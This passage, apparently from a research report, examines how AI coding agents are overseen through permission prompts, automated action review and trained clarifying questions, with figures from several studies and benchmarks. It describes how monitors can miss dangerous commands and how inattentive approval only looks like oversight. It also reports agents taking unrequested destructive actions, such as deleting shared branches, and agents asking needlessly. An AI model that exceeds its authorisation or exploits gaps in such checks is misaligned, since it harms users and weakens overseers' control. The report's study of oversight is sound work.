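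Anthropic has an interest in the result, because a company that sells agents benefits when users let them work for longer. It published the study when it made the automated check the default on most plans, and it reports that business customers who use the check complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Still, 800 cases against 6 is too large a gap for small flaws in the study's design to explain. Willison (2026), an independent developer commenting on the study in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but points out that the check would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

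Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence, because a language model graded the sessions and nobody assigned users to a mode. Anthropic's guide recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious.

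Evidence from code review suggests that people also become less critical over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over that period.

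Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also wrote fewer comments. But their study did not measure code quality directly, and the agents received updates during the period it covered. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less.

### Why people reject plans but not prompts

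A 97% approval rate has at least two explanations. Users may read every prompt and reject the 3% of commands that are unwanted, or they may read only half the prompts while 6% of the commands are unwanted, so that half of those get through. If users at work were as inattentive as the testers, up to 22% of the commands could be unwanted without the rejection rate rising above 3%.

Even if users read everything, the agent would learn little from each answer, because it could have predicted nearly all of them. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of information. An answer that is "no" 3% of the time carries 0.19 bits on average, and one that is "no" 39% of the time carries 0.96. An answer about a plan can therefore give the agent about five times as much information, and the user may also say what to change.

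Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, since a plain "no" to a prompt could mean either. They also warn that an agent shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. For example, a team lead who has approved 30 deletions in a row may just want the prompts to stop.

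Anthropic takes the 39% as a sign that users scrutinise plans more than prompts. That may be right, but several other things could produce the same difference:

- A plan contains many decisions. If a plan has 16 independent steps and users would accept each one 97% of the time, they would accept all 16 only 61% of the time, which gives a 39% rejection rate without any extra attention.
- A plan shows more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts plans and previews of file changes among the most informative things an agent can present for approval, and a raw command on a single line among the least.
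- People probably ask for plans when a task is large or unfamiliar, so there is more to disagree about.
- Rejecting a plan may just be a way to add a detail before the work starts.

A company could test how much attention matters by planting the same mistake in a plan and in a permission prompt, then comparing how often users notice it in each.

### What the stops cost

Over-asking most obviously wastes users' time. If users refuse 3% of prompts, they answer about 33 for each action they stop. At 10 seconds each, that takes five and a half minutes, which is worthwhile if the action would have wasted more time than that. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that an agent is over-asking. The agent may also sit idle until someone answers, so a prompt that appears just after the user leaves for lunch can delay the task by an hour.

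Broken concentration can add much more. *Task Interruptions in Requirements Engineering* (2017) explains this using the problem state, the information a person must keep in mind to do a task. People can use only one problem state at a time, and the longer they are away from a task, the longer they need to reconstruct its problem state. The delay before they are working properly again is called the resumption lag.

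By this account, a prompt matters more if the user has turned to a difficult problem elsewhere and has to work out what the agent is doing than if they are already following its work or can answer without thinking. If leaving and returning to other work takes a minute and a half, as in the batching example, the 33 prompts take 55 minutes for each action stopped.

People can protect their concentration by approving prompts without reading them, but then the prompts no longer catch bad commands. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 shows a command that would waste ten hours. A user who always noticed it would save an average of 36 seconds per prompt, well over the 10 seconds needed to read one. If the user noticed only 13.6% of such commands, the testers' overall rate, the saving would drop to about 5 seconds. At the 5% rate seen late in sessions, it would be less than 2 seconds. Inattention can therefore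 remove a prompt's value, as unreliable answers did in the earlier calculation.

Inattentive approval can also look like oversight to everyone else. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

Other users switch the checks off. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Prompting too often can therefore lead users to approve every later action of the same kind, including the rare dangerous one.

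*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and people's files. User review was part of the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had turned on a mode that allows everything. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. The study covers only reported problems, so it can't show how often turning off the checks leads to harm.

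People who switch off approval prompts sometimes still supervise the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users. Many experienced users seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. That works only while somebody is watching, which is less likely when an agent runs overnight.

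### Automated review in place of prompts

Several companies now have a language model review routine actions, so that the agent stops for a person less often. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, works roughly as follows:

1. Fixed rules and the user's own settings decide the simple cases. Reading a file needs no review, and neither does editing one inside the project, where the user can see and reverse the change.
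2. A quick check looks at the remaining actions. It allows those it judges safe and flags anything doubtful.
3. A slower check reasons about each flagged action and decides whether the user authorised it. Both checks see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might talk them into a bad decision.
4. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

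In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project), and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. The check would block this because the request was vague, the deletion is permanent, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

Kiro's review can approve an action, block it, or ask the user if it can't decide. In a week of internal use, permission rules settled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the other 30%. It handled about 97% of those without asking, sent about 2% to the user, and blocked fewer than 1%. That is about six questions from the review per 1,000 actions, compared with the earlier 158 prompts per 1,000 tool calls. The two figures may come from different users, and some rules may also have required Kiro to ask.

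OpenAI reports a similar reduction in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Its coding agent, Codex, stops for human approval about 200 times less often with automated review than with manual approval. The paper illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can affect. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approves 713 and rejects seven. The agent finds a safer alternative to four of the rejected actions and asks the user about the other three.

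*Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article (Vorwerck, 2026), reports that Claude Code now runs nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. That figure measures convenience, and an agent that never asked anything would score even higher.

Customers in the same article keep some decisions for themselves. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every action that touches production infrastructure, the live systems its customers depend on. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set the automated review not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic likewise recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It wrote in March that automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt.

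In the simulated day that Salerno and colleagues describe, rules that users wrote in advance stopped fewer excessive actions than approving each action or having a model review it.

Automated review is weakest where the user's wishes are unclear. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (the pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that stating the limits of a task in the request greatly reduced such errors in three products. This suggests that a reviewer can't work out what the user wants if the request doesn't say.

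### The questions that remain

The February study also looked at why Claude Code stops of its own accord. Anthropic had a language model group the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
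| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Nearly half of the stops concerned a choice of method or the meaning of a request, where reasonable people are most likely to disagree. Only about one in nine was a request for approval.

Both clarifying questions and human interruptions became more common as tasks became more complex, and questions rose faster. In the study's main text, Anthropic reports that the agent asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The study's summary, which the investment professionals' body CFA UK reproduces, contains a different but compatible comparison, that on the most complex tasks the agent asks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. The software company Cosmic gives figures for the second comparison, with questions in 16.4% of turns and interruptions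 in 7.1%, a ratio of 2.3 to 1.

Neither comparison shows that the questions were worth asking. Anthropic suggests that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but an agent with poor judgement might also ask more on complex tasks, because there is more to ask about. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks.

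The same data suggest that agents sometimes ask too little. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32%). The agent could have prevented some of these interruptions by asking a question, but not those where it had no reason to suspect a problem.

Users seem to want some of these questions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. People also stepped in more often because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). The researchers suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, rather than only asking for approval of individual actions.

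A company could check whether its agent's questions are worthwhile by having the agent record what it would do without an answer, then counting how often the answer changes that. With the earlier figures of 2 minutes for a question and an hour for a mistake, one changed action in 30 is enough to justify asking, so an agent isn't necessarily over-asking even if most answers confirm what it would have done.

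## Training and testing agents to ask at the right moments

If an agent asks too often or too rarely, the company can try training it differently. Ordinary training discourages questions because annotators and automated judges usually score a single response before the user can reply.

### Why a question loses to an answer

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses to the team lead's instruction. In one, the agent has archived the files. In the other, it asks whether to archive or delete them. The 60 people who want the files archived prefer the first response because the job is done, while the 40 who want them deleted prefer the question. A reward model trained on this split learns a margin of 0.41 in favour of acting. But in the version where either mistake wastes an hour, archiving without asking wastes 24 minutes on average, while asking takes 2. The margin doesn't reflect this difference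 because the comparison records only how many people preferred each response, not how much they stood to lose.

Language models that act as judges also seem to rate answers above clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues collected responses to underspecified requests and had a judge model score each one out of 10. Responses that covered several readings of the request averaged 8.48, and clarifying questions averaged 6.94. The gap may not be entirely bias, because an answer that covers every reading can save the user a reply, and the two groups may also have differed in quality. But the judge scored each question without access to what the assistant would have done with the user's reply.

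The researchers then used one of their distributional reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to real user requests. Eight of the prompts were underspecified. In six of those, one of the models asked for clarification, and its response lost five times. A judge choosing at random would reject the clarifying response at least five times out of six about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence on its own. On 21 other prompts, models differed over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying response every time.

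Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. That would stop the benchmarks from penalising agents for asking questions, but it wouldn't reward good questions, so a designer who wants an agent to ask well needs a separate test.

A model told to ask when necessary may still ask at the wrong times. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) gave a small model a prompt that let it choose between asking and answering. It asked for clarification on 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones. They also trained the model to imitate about 1,300 example conversations that included clarifying questions. This improved its answers, but the model never asked a question.

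### Scoring the conversation that follows

Zhang and Choi, who also worked on *Diverging Preferences*, had proposed a remedy with Knox in 2024, in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. The idea is to judge a response by the conversation it leads to:

1. Take an ambiguous request and list several things that users might have meant by it.
2. Generate candidate responses, some of which answer and some of which ask.
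3. For each question, simulate the reply of each kind of user and the assistant's next response.
4. Compare the final responses with what each user wanted, and mark the candidate that served users better as the preferred one.

The developer then trains the assistant on these preferences in the usual way. In the team folder example, archiving without asking satisfies 60 people in 100, while asking first and then taking the right action satisfies all 100, so training now favors asking.

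By the same count, asking also scores higher when people divide 97 to 3, or even 99 to 1, unless the developer subtracts points for the interruption. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that such training methods typically assume the burdens are the same for every user. These methods also tend to assume that the conversation ends once the assistant commits to an answer, which leaves out users who would happily correct a wrong guess. Li and colleagues object that the labels are only binary. If an agent asks three questions and then does well, a label of "better" doesn't show which of the three helped.

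### Rewarding the information in an answer

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, gives a separate reward for each clarifying question. They trained models on questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous. For example, someone asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. GPT-4o simulates a user who has one year in mind and says which if asked. The model makes five attempts at each table question. Each attempt can earn three kinds of reward, and training strengthens the behaviour in the attempts that earn more than the group's average.

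One is for the final answer, scored from 0 to 1 by how closely its words match the correct answer. Another is for the information in the user's reply. A separate copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without that reply:

information reward = 0.3 × (ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without it)).

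If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the difference is ln 3, about 1.1, and the reward for the question is 0.33. The researchers cap the difference so that one lucky question can't dominate. A vague question gets little reward. When an untrained model asked for "more context" about the loss carryforward, the user only repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and got the figure right.

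The third reward is for timing, and depends on a label in the data that marks each question as ambiguous or clear:

| | Model asks | Model answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

These are the results on 1,952 test questions, about 16% of them ambiguous, with a model of 7 billion parameters:

| | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
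| Always answers at once | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt lets it choose | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Imitates example conversations | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the timing reward | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the information reward | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |

The last two rows suggest that the timing reward mostly teaches the model when to ask. Without it, the model also asked worse questions. It often answered its own question without waiting for the user, or restated the request without asking anything. The information reward mostly makes the questions more useful. When the model asked something, its answer score was 0.77 with this reward and 0.70 without it.

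When Li and colleagues had the model in training score its own questions, instead of having an unchanging copy score them, the answer score fell to 0.61 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous questions. A model's scoring can change as it learns, so if it scores itself, the same question may earn a different reward later in training.

Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows could be chance. Li and colleagues also tried timing rewards of 0.1 and 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the answer score dropped to 0.70 both times. Either the method is sensitive to this setting or runs vary a lot, so a designer who copies the method should expect to do some tuning.

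CIGAsk also didn't make the model ask about everything. On two sets of general knowledge questions that it hadn't trained on, the model asked about 6% of one set and 9% of the other, and answered about as well as before. But all of these tests involve answering questions, where a mistake produces a wrong answer on the screen. The ambiguity labels don't record how much harm a mistake would do. The folder with personal data, where people split 97 to 3, would probably be labelled "clear", and training would then penalise the agent for asking about it.

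### Charging for questions and for mistakes

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalizes both kinds of error. Its simulated household robot helps one person at a time over several days. The robot sees the start of an activity, has to work out how to help with the rest, and can ask about the person's aim or the specific help needed. After each day, the robot trains on what happened.

One version of PACT learns by minimising

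loss = c_err × e × P(act) + c_ask × P(ask),

where e is 1 if acting without a question would lead to a mistake and 0 if it wouldn't. The robot pays c_ask for every question, including the useful ones, and c_err for every mistake that a question would have prevented. A perfectly trained robot therefore asks when the chance of a mistake is above c_ask/c_err, which builds the earlier threshold for a single question into training.

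He and colleagues' main version learns by trial and error from a different set of rewards, where c is the price of a question:

| | A question was needed | No question was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | 1 − c | −c |
| Robot acts | −1 | 1 |

These rewards set a high bar for asking. If p is the chance that a question is needed, asking earns p − c on average and acting earns 1 − 2p, so asking is better only when p is above (1 + c)/3. Even with no penalty for asking (c = 0), the robot should ask only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. This is because it loses the full point for acting correctly when it asks a needless question, even though the task still turns out well. If a question takes 2 minutes and each mistake wastes an hour, the robot should instead ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 3.3%.

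CIGAsk's timing reward on its own also has a threshold of one third, though the other two rewards can lower it. An agent trained with either table might learn to ask about a 60–40 split and ignore the 97–3 one, so designers should work out the threshold their rewards imply before training on them.

In the simulations, both trained versions of PACT helped accurately without asking the most questions. A prompt with a couple of examples also led to high accuracy on specific tasks, but did so by asking more often than any other method. Two prompts that had the model reason in several steps led it to ask too rarely, so it made mistakes that a question could have prevented. The trained robots often asked a lot at first and less as they learned about the person.

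He and colleagues also propose a single score for comparing robots: accuracy divided by the sum of 1 and the average number of questions per step. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6. A robot that asks at every step and is always right scores only 0.5, even if each mistake wastes an hour and each question takes 2 minutes. The score therefore suits only settings where mistakes do little harm.

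A designer who can't decide how heavily to penalize questions can limit their number during training. One of the methods that Pugnana and colleagues propose first trains a model that always receives the expert's input. It then trains a second model without that input, together with a rule for choosing between the two. This order lets the rule learn where the expert's input improves the result, while limiting its use to a fixed share of cases.

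### Counting right and wrong questions

Testing an agent requires counting both the unnecessary questions it asks and the necessary ones it fails to ask. Suppose an agent handles 100 tasks, 30 of which need a question. It asks 40 questions, 24 of which are needed. Its precision, the share of its questions that were needed, is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Its recall, the share of needed questions that it asked, is 24 out of 30, or 80%.

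Suppose each question takes c minutes and each missed question wastes 60. The agent asked 40 questions and missed 6, so its total is 40c + 360 minutes, compared with 100c for an agent that always asks and 1,800 for one that never does.

| Minutes per question | This agent | Always asking | Never asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 440 | 200 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 760 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 40 | 1,960 | 4,000 | 1,800 |

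The agent beats one that always asks only if a question takes more than 6 minutes, and beats one that never asks only if a question takes less than 36. At 2 minutes, all its selectivity makes things worse, because the 60 questions it avoids save 120 minutes and the 6 it misses waste 360. (Always asking would look less attractive if people became annoyed or careless after dozens of questions.)

The agent that makes more correct decisions can therefore be the worse one. Suppose a second agent asks only 20 times, and 18 of those questions are needed, giving it a precision of 90% and a recall of 60%. It chooses correctly between asking and acting in 86 tasks, compared with 78 for the first agent. But if each question takes 2 minutes, it wastes 760 minutes, compared with 440 for the first agent. It wastes less time than the first agent only if each question takes more than 18 minutes.

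CIGAsk looks worse by the same arithmetic. Among 1,000 questions of which 160 are ambiguous, the model in the table would request clarification roughly 358 times, but only 140 of those requests would be about ambiguous questions, which gives a precision of 39% and a recall of 87%. When Li and colleagues applied the same training to a different base model, Gemma 2, it requested clarification on about 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones, for a precision of about 83%. If each failure to clarify an ambiguous question wasted an hour, the first model would still be the better choice when each request takes less than about 3 minutes.

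### Removing information from long tasks

To count needed questions, a tester has to know which tasks need one. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, create such tasks by removing information from complete instructions. They draw on the same collections of short jobs, office tasks and software repairs as the timing experiment by Gulati and colleagues. Their method has three stages:

1. A language model splits the instructions into pieces and estimates how much each one matters and how easily an agent could guess it.
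2. It removes one or two pieces that matter and are hard to guess.
3. Agents attempt each shortened task several times. If they always fail, the missing piece was critical. If they sometimes succeed, the task counts as "divergent", and if they always succeed, the gap was harmless.

The third stage is the most useful because it records what happens when agents don't know the removed piece of information, instead of relying on someone's opinion about what is ambiguous. The researchers also discard cases where removing a piece leaves a different but complete task. For example, "find all users" is a clear request, even if the original asked only for users between 18 and 34.

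The finished benchmark has 285 tasks, of which 121 have a critical gap, 94 are divergent and 70 have a harmless gap. A simulated user answers questions about the missing pieces and tells the agent to use its best judgement about everything else.

These are the results on the short jobs with software tools. The models date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones have replaced them. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

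| Model | Attempts with a question | Solved without asking | Solved when able to ask | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |

Gain per question is the rise in the success rate, in percentage points, divided by the number of questions the model asked. With 100 tasks, a gain of 0.17 means Sonnet solved one more task for about every six questions. GPT-5.2 needed about 15 questions per additional task, and Pu and colleagues conclude that it asks too much. But if a failed task wastes an hour and each question takes 2 minutes, asking 15 questions to prevent one failure still saves half an hour.

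The software repair results also suggest that agents shouldn't be judged by gain per question alone. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in only 11% of attempts and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question in the study, 0.24, but it asked in only 18% of attempts, and the share of tasks it solved rose by just 5 percentage points.

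### What one sentence about the user changes

Pu and colleagues also varied how Sonnet's instructions described the user. One version described a supervisor who was sitting with the agent and waiting to answer. Another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. A third described someone who was working on something else but available. The scores measure how much the ability to ask raised the average share of a task's checks that the agent passed.

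| User | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 |

Changing a description of a sentence or two more than doubled the number of questions, so a designer can change how often an agent asks without any training. The gain from each extra question fell sharply, though. Going from the executive description to no description added 62 questions and 6.6 points, about 0.11 points per extra question. Going from no description to the supervisor description added 80 questions but only 2.3 points, about 0.03 per extra question. The average gain per question doesn't show this drop, because it was about 0.13 with both the executive description and no description.

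How often the agent asked also depended somewhat on what was missing. It asked about once per attempt when the gap was critical and a supervisor was waiting, and about once every five attempts when the gap was harmless and the user was busy.

### How the questions fail

A language model judge then looked for faults in the attempts where agents had asked something. An attempt could have several faults. The most common was a poorly formed question, which appeared in 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's attempts and 97% of GPT-5.2's, mainly because agents packed several questions into one. Between 35% and 47% of attempts had a question about the wrong thing. The judge found too many questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's, and too few in 21% to 31% of attempts, depending on the model. Of the attempts that failed the task, 48% had too few questions.

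These labels need to be interpreted with care. Putting two questions in one message isn't always a fault, because it can save the user an interruption, as batching does. The judge may also have missed some timing problems. It blamed timing in at most 4% of attempts, but Gulati and colleagues found that models often ask when much of the work is already done. A judge reading a transcript may not notice which actions a well-informed agent would have skipped.

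A more basic limit is that every gap in LHAW has one right answer, found in the original instructions. Pu and colleagues deliberately exclude requests with several valid readings. A good score therefore means that an agent notices missing facts, but not necessarily that it notices when reasonable people would want different things.

*ABISS* (2026), a newer benchmark, covers a wider range of cases by giving agents some questions about a database that are answerable as written, some that are ambiguous and some that are impossible to answer. For the impossible ones, the simulated user treats every clarifying question as irrelevant, so an agent can't succeed just by asking about everything.

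### Instructions that fit more than one thing

An instruction can seem precise to the person giving it but fit more than one object. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied this with a puzzle in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. A person sees a pattern of four pieces and describes them one at a time. An AI sees 24 pieces, many of them similar, and has to place the right ones. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and there are several pink pieces, the AI should ask which one.

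Three models seldom asked for clarification when researchers replayed recorded instructions to them. GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. The AI in the original recordings had placed the wrong piece nearly half the time.

GPT-5 asked about twice as often on turns where the original AI had chosen the wrong piece (22.3%) as on turns where it had chosen correctly (11.1%). About 64% of its questions came on turns where the original AI was wrong, but it didn't ask on most of those turns. When the models got a written description of the pieces instead of a picture, GPT-5 asked more often but about equally on both kinds of turn. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to show whether they were more likely to ask when the original AI was wrong. The comparison is also imperfect because the original AI was GPT-4.1, and a newer model may not have needed help on the same turns.

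As the researchers made the instructions vaguer, the models made more errors and stated more uncertainty. But when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while stated uncertainty barely changed. The models often switched to one of the similar pieces and were almost as confident as before. An agent choosing between folders called "team-old" and "team_old" could make the same mistake, so a designer may want ordinary code to check for similar names before any deletion.

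Poelitz and colleagues then tested whether people catch such mistakes. They showed people recorded turns and asked what they would do next. These are the results for the 167 people who couldn't see the puzzle board:

| What the AI's message contained | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79% | 78% |
| A precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
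| A description, plus doubt on some of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| A description, plus doubt when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell correct moves from wrong ones. A precise description alone helped them catch more mistakes and made them no more likely to reject correct moves. In the third row, the researchers used the right answers to decide where the AI should express doubt, which no real agent can do. In the fourth, they used the model's own uncertainty instead, and people caught only slightly more mistakes while rejecting many more correct moves. An agent that can't tell when it is wrong does better to state exactly what it is about to do, for example by naming the folder and giving the number of files, than to add "I'm not sure".

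### How far simulated users match people

Nearly all of this training and testing relies on language models that simulate the user, because thousands of conversations with real people would take too long. If simulated users behave differently from people, agents may learn to ask the wrong questions.

Simulated users can look convincing but still behave differently from real ones. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of coding sessions, four annotators compared pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They wrongly chose the simulated session 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for real users, and used polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you" about twice as often.

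Answering as a person would matters more for a simulated user than looking real, and the results on this are mixed. In *InteractComp* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous searches, GPT-4o and two people each answered 100 of an agent's questions with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". GPT-4o's agreement with the two people was 0.76 and 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *ABISS* has several models vote on whether a clarifying question is relevant. In a manual check, their verdict was correct 98.4% of the time when the vote was unanimous and 70.2% when it wasn't. The models probably split on the agents' borderline questions, so the simulated user is least reliable in the cases that matter most for learning when to ask.

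Some simulated users also decline to answer too often. *Beyond expert users* (2026) compared a simulated shopper with people on 50 clarifying questions, and the two agreed on 74% of them. People would have declined only 59% of the questions that the simulated shopper declined. An agent trained with this shopper would get no answer to some good questions and might stop asking them.

Some simulated users are too helpful. When PACT's robot asks what the person wants, it always receives the true answer. PACT checked that its simulated people had realistic routines, but that doesn't guarantee realistic answers. Real people misread questions, change their minds and reply "whatever you think", so an agent trained only on perfect answers will overestimate how useful it is to ask.

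Li and colleagues measured how a poor simulated user affects training. When a much smaller model replaced GPT-4o as the user, the trained agent's answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.68, and it asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous questions, down from 87%. The small model's replies matched what the user was supposed to want in only one of the eight ambiguous cases checked. A somewhat larger model got all eight right, and the agent trained with it did almost as well as the one trained with GPT-4o.

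Judging the result is a separate skill. In the question-answering tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, for example, the simulated user also decides whether to accept a reply or correct it. A high rate of agreement with people's verdicts can be misleading. If people would accept 80 of 100 replies, a simulated user that accepts everything agrees with them 80% of the time but misses all 20 replies they would reject.

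A designer can still use simulated users to compare early versions of an agent, and then test the best ones with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) includes a short questionnaire that would suit the tests with people. It asks whether the agent asked too few clarifying questions, too many or about the right number, and how much effort the answers took. People who don't notice a mistake can't report that the agent should have asked a question to avoid it, so the designer should also compare the finished work with what each person wanted.
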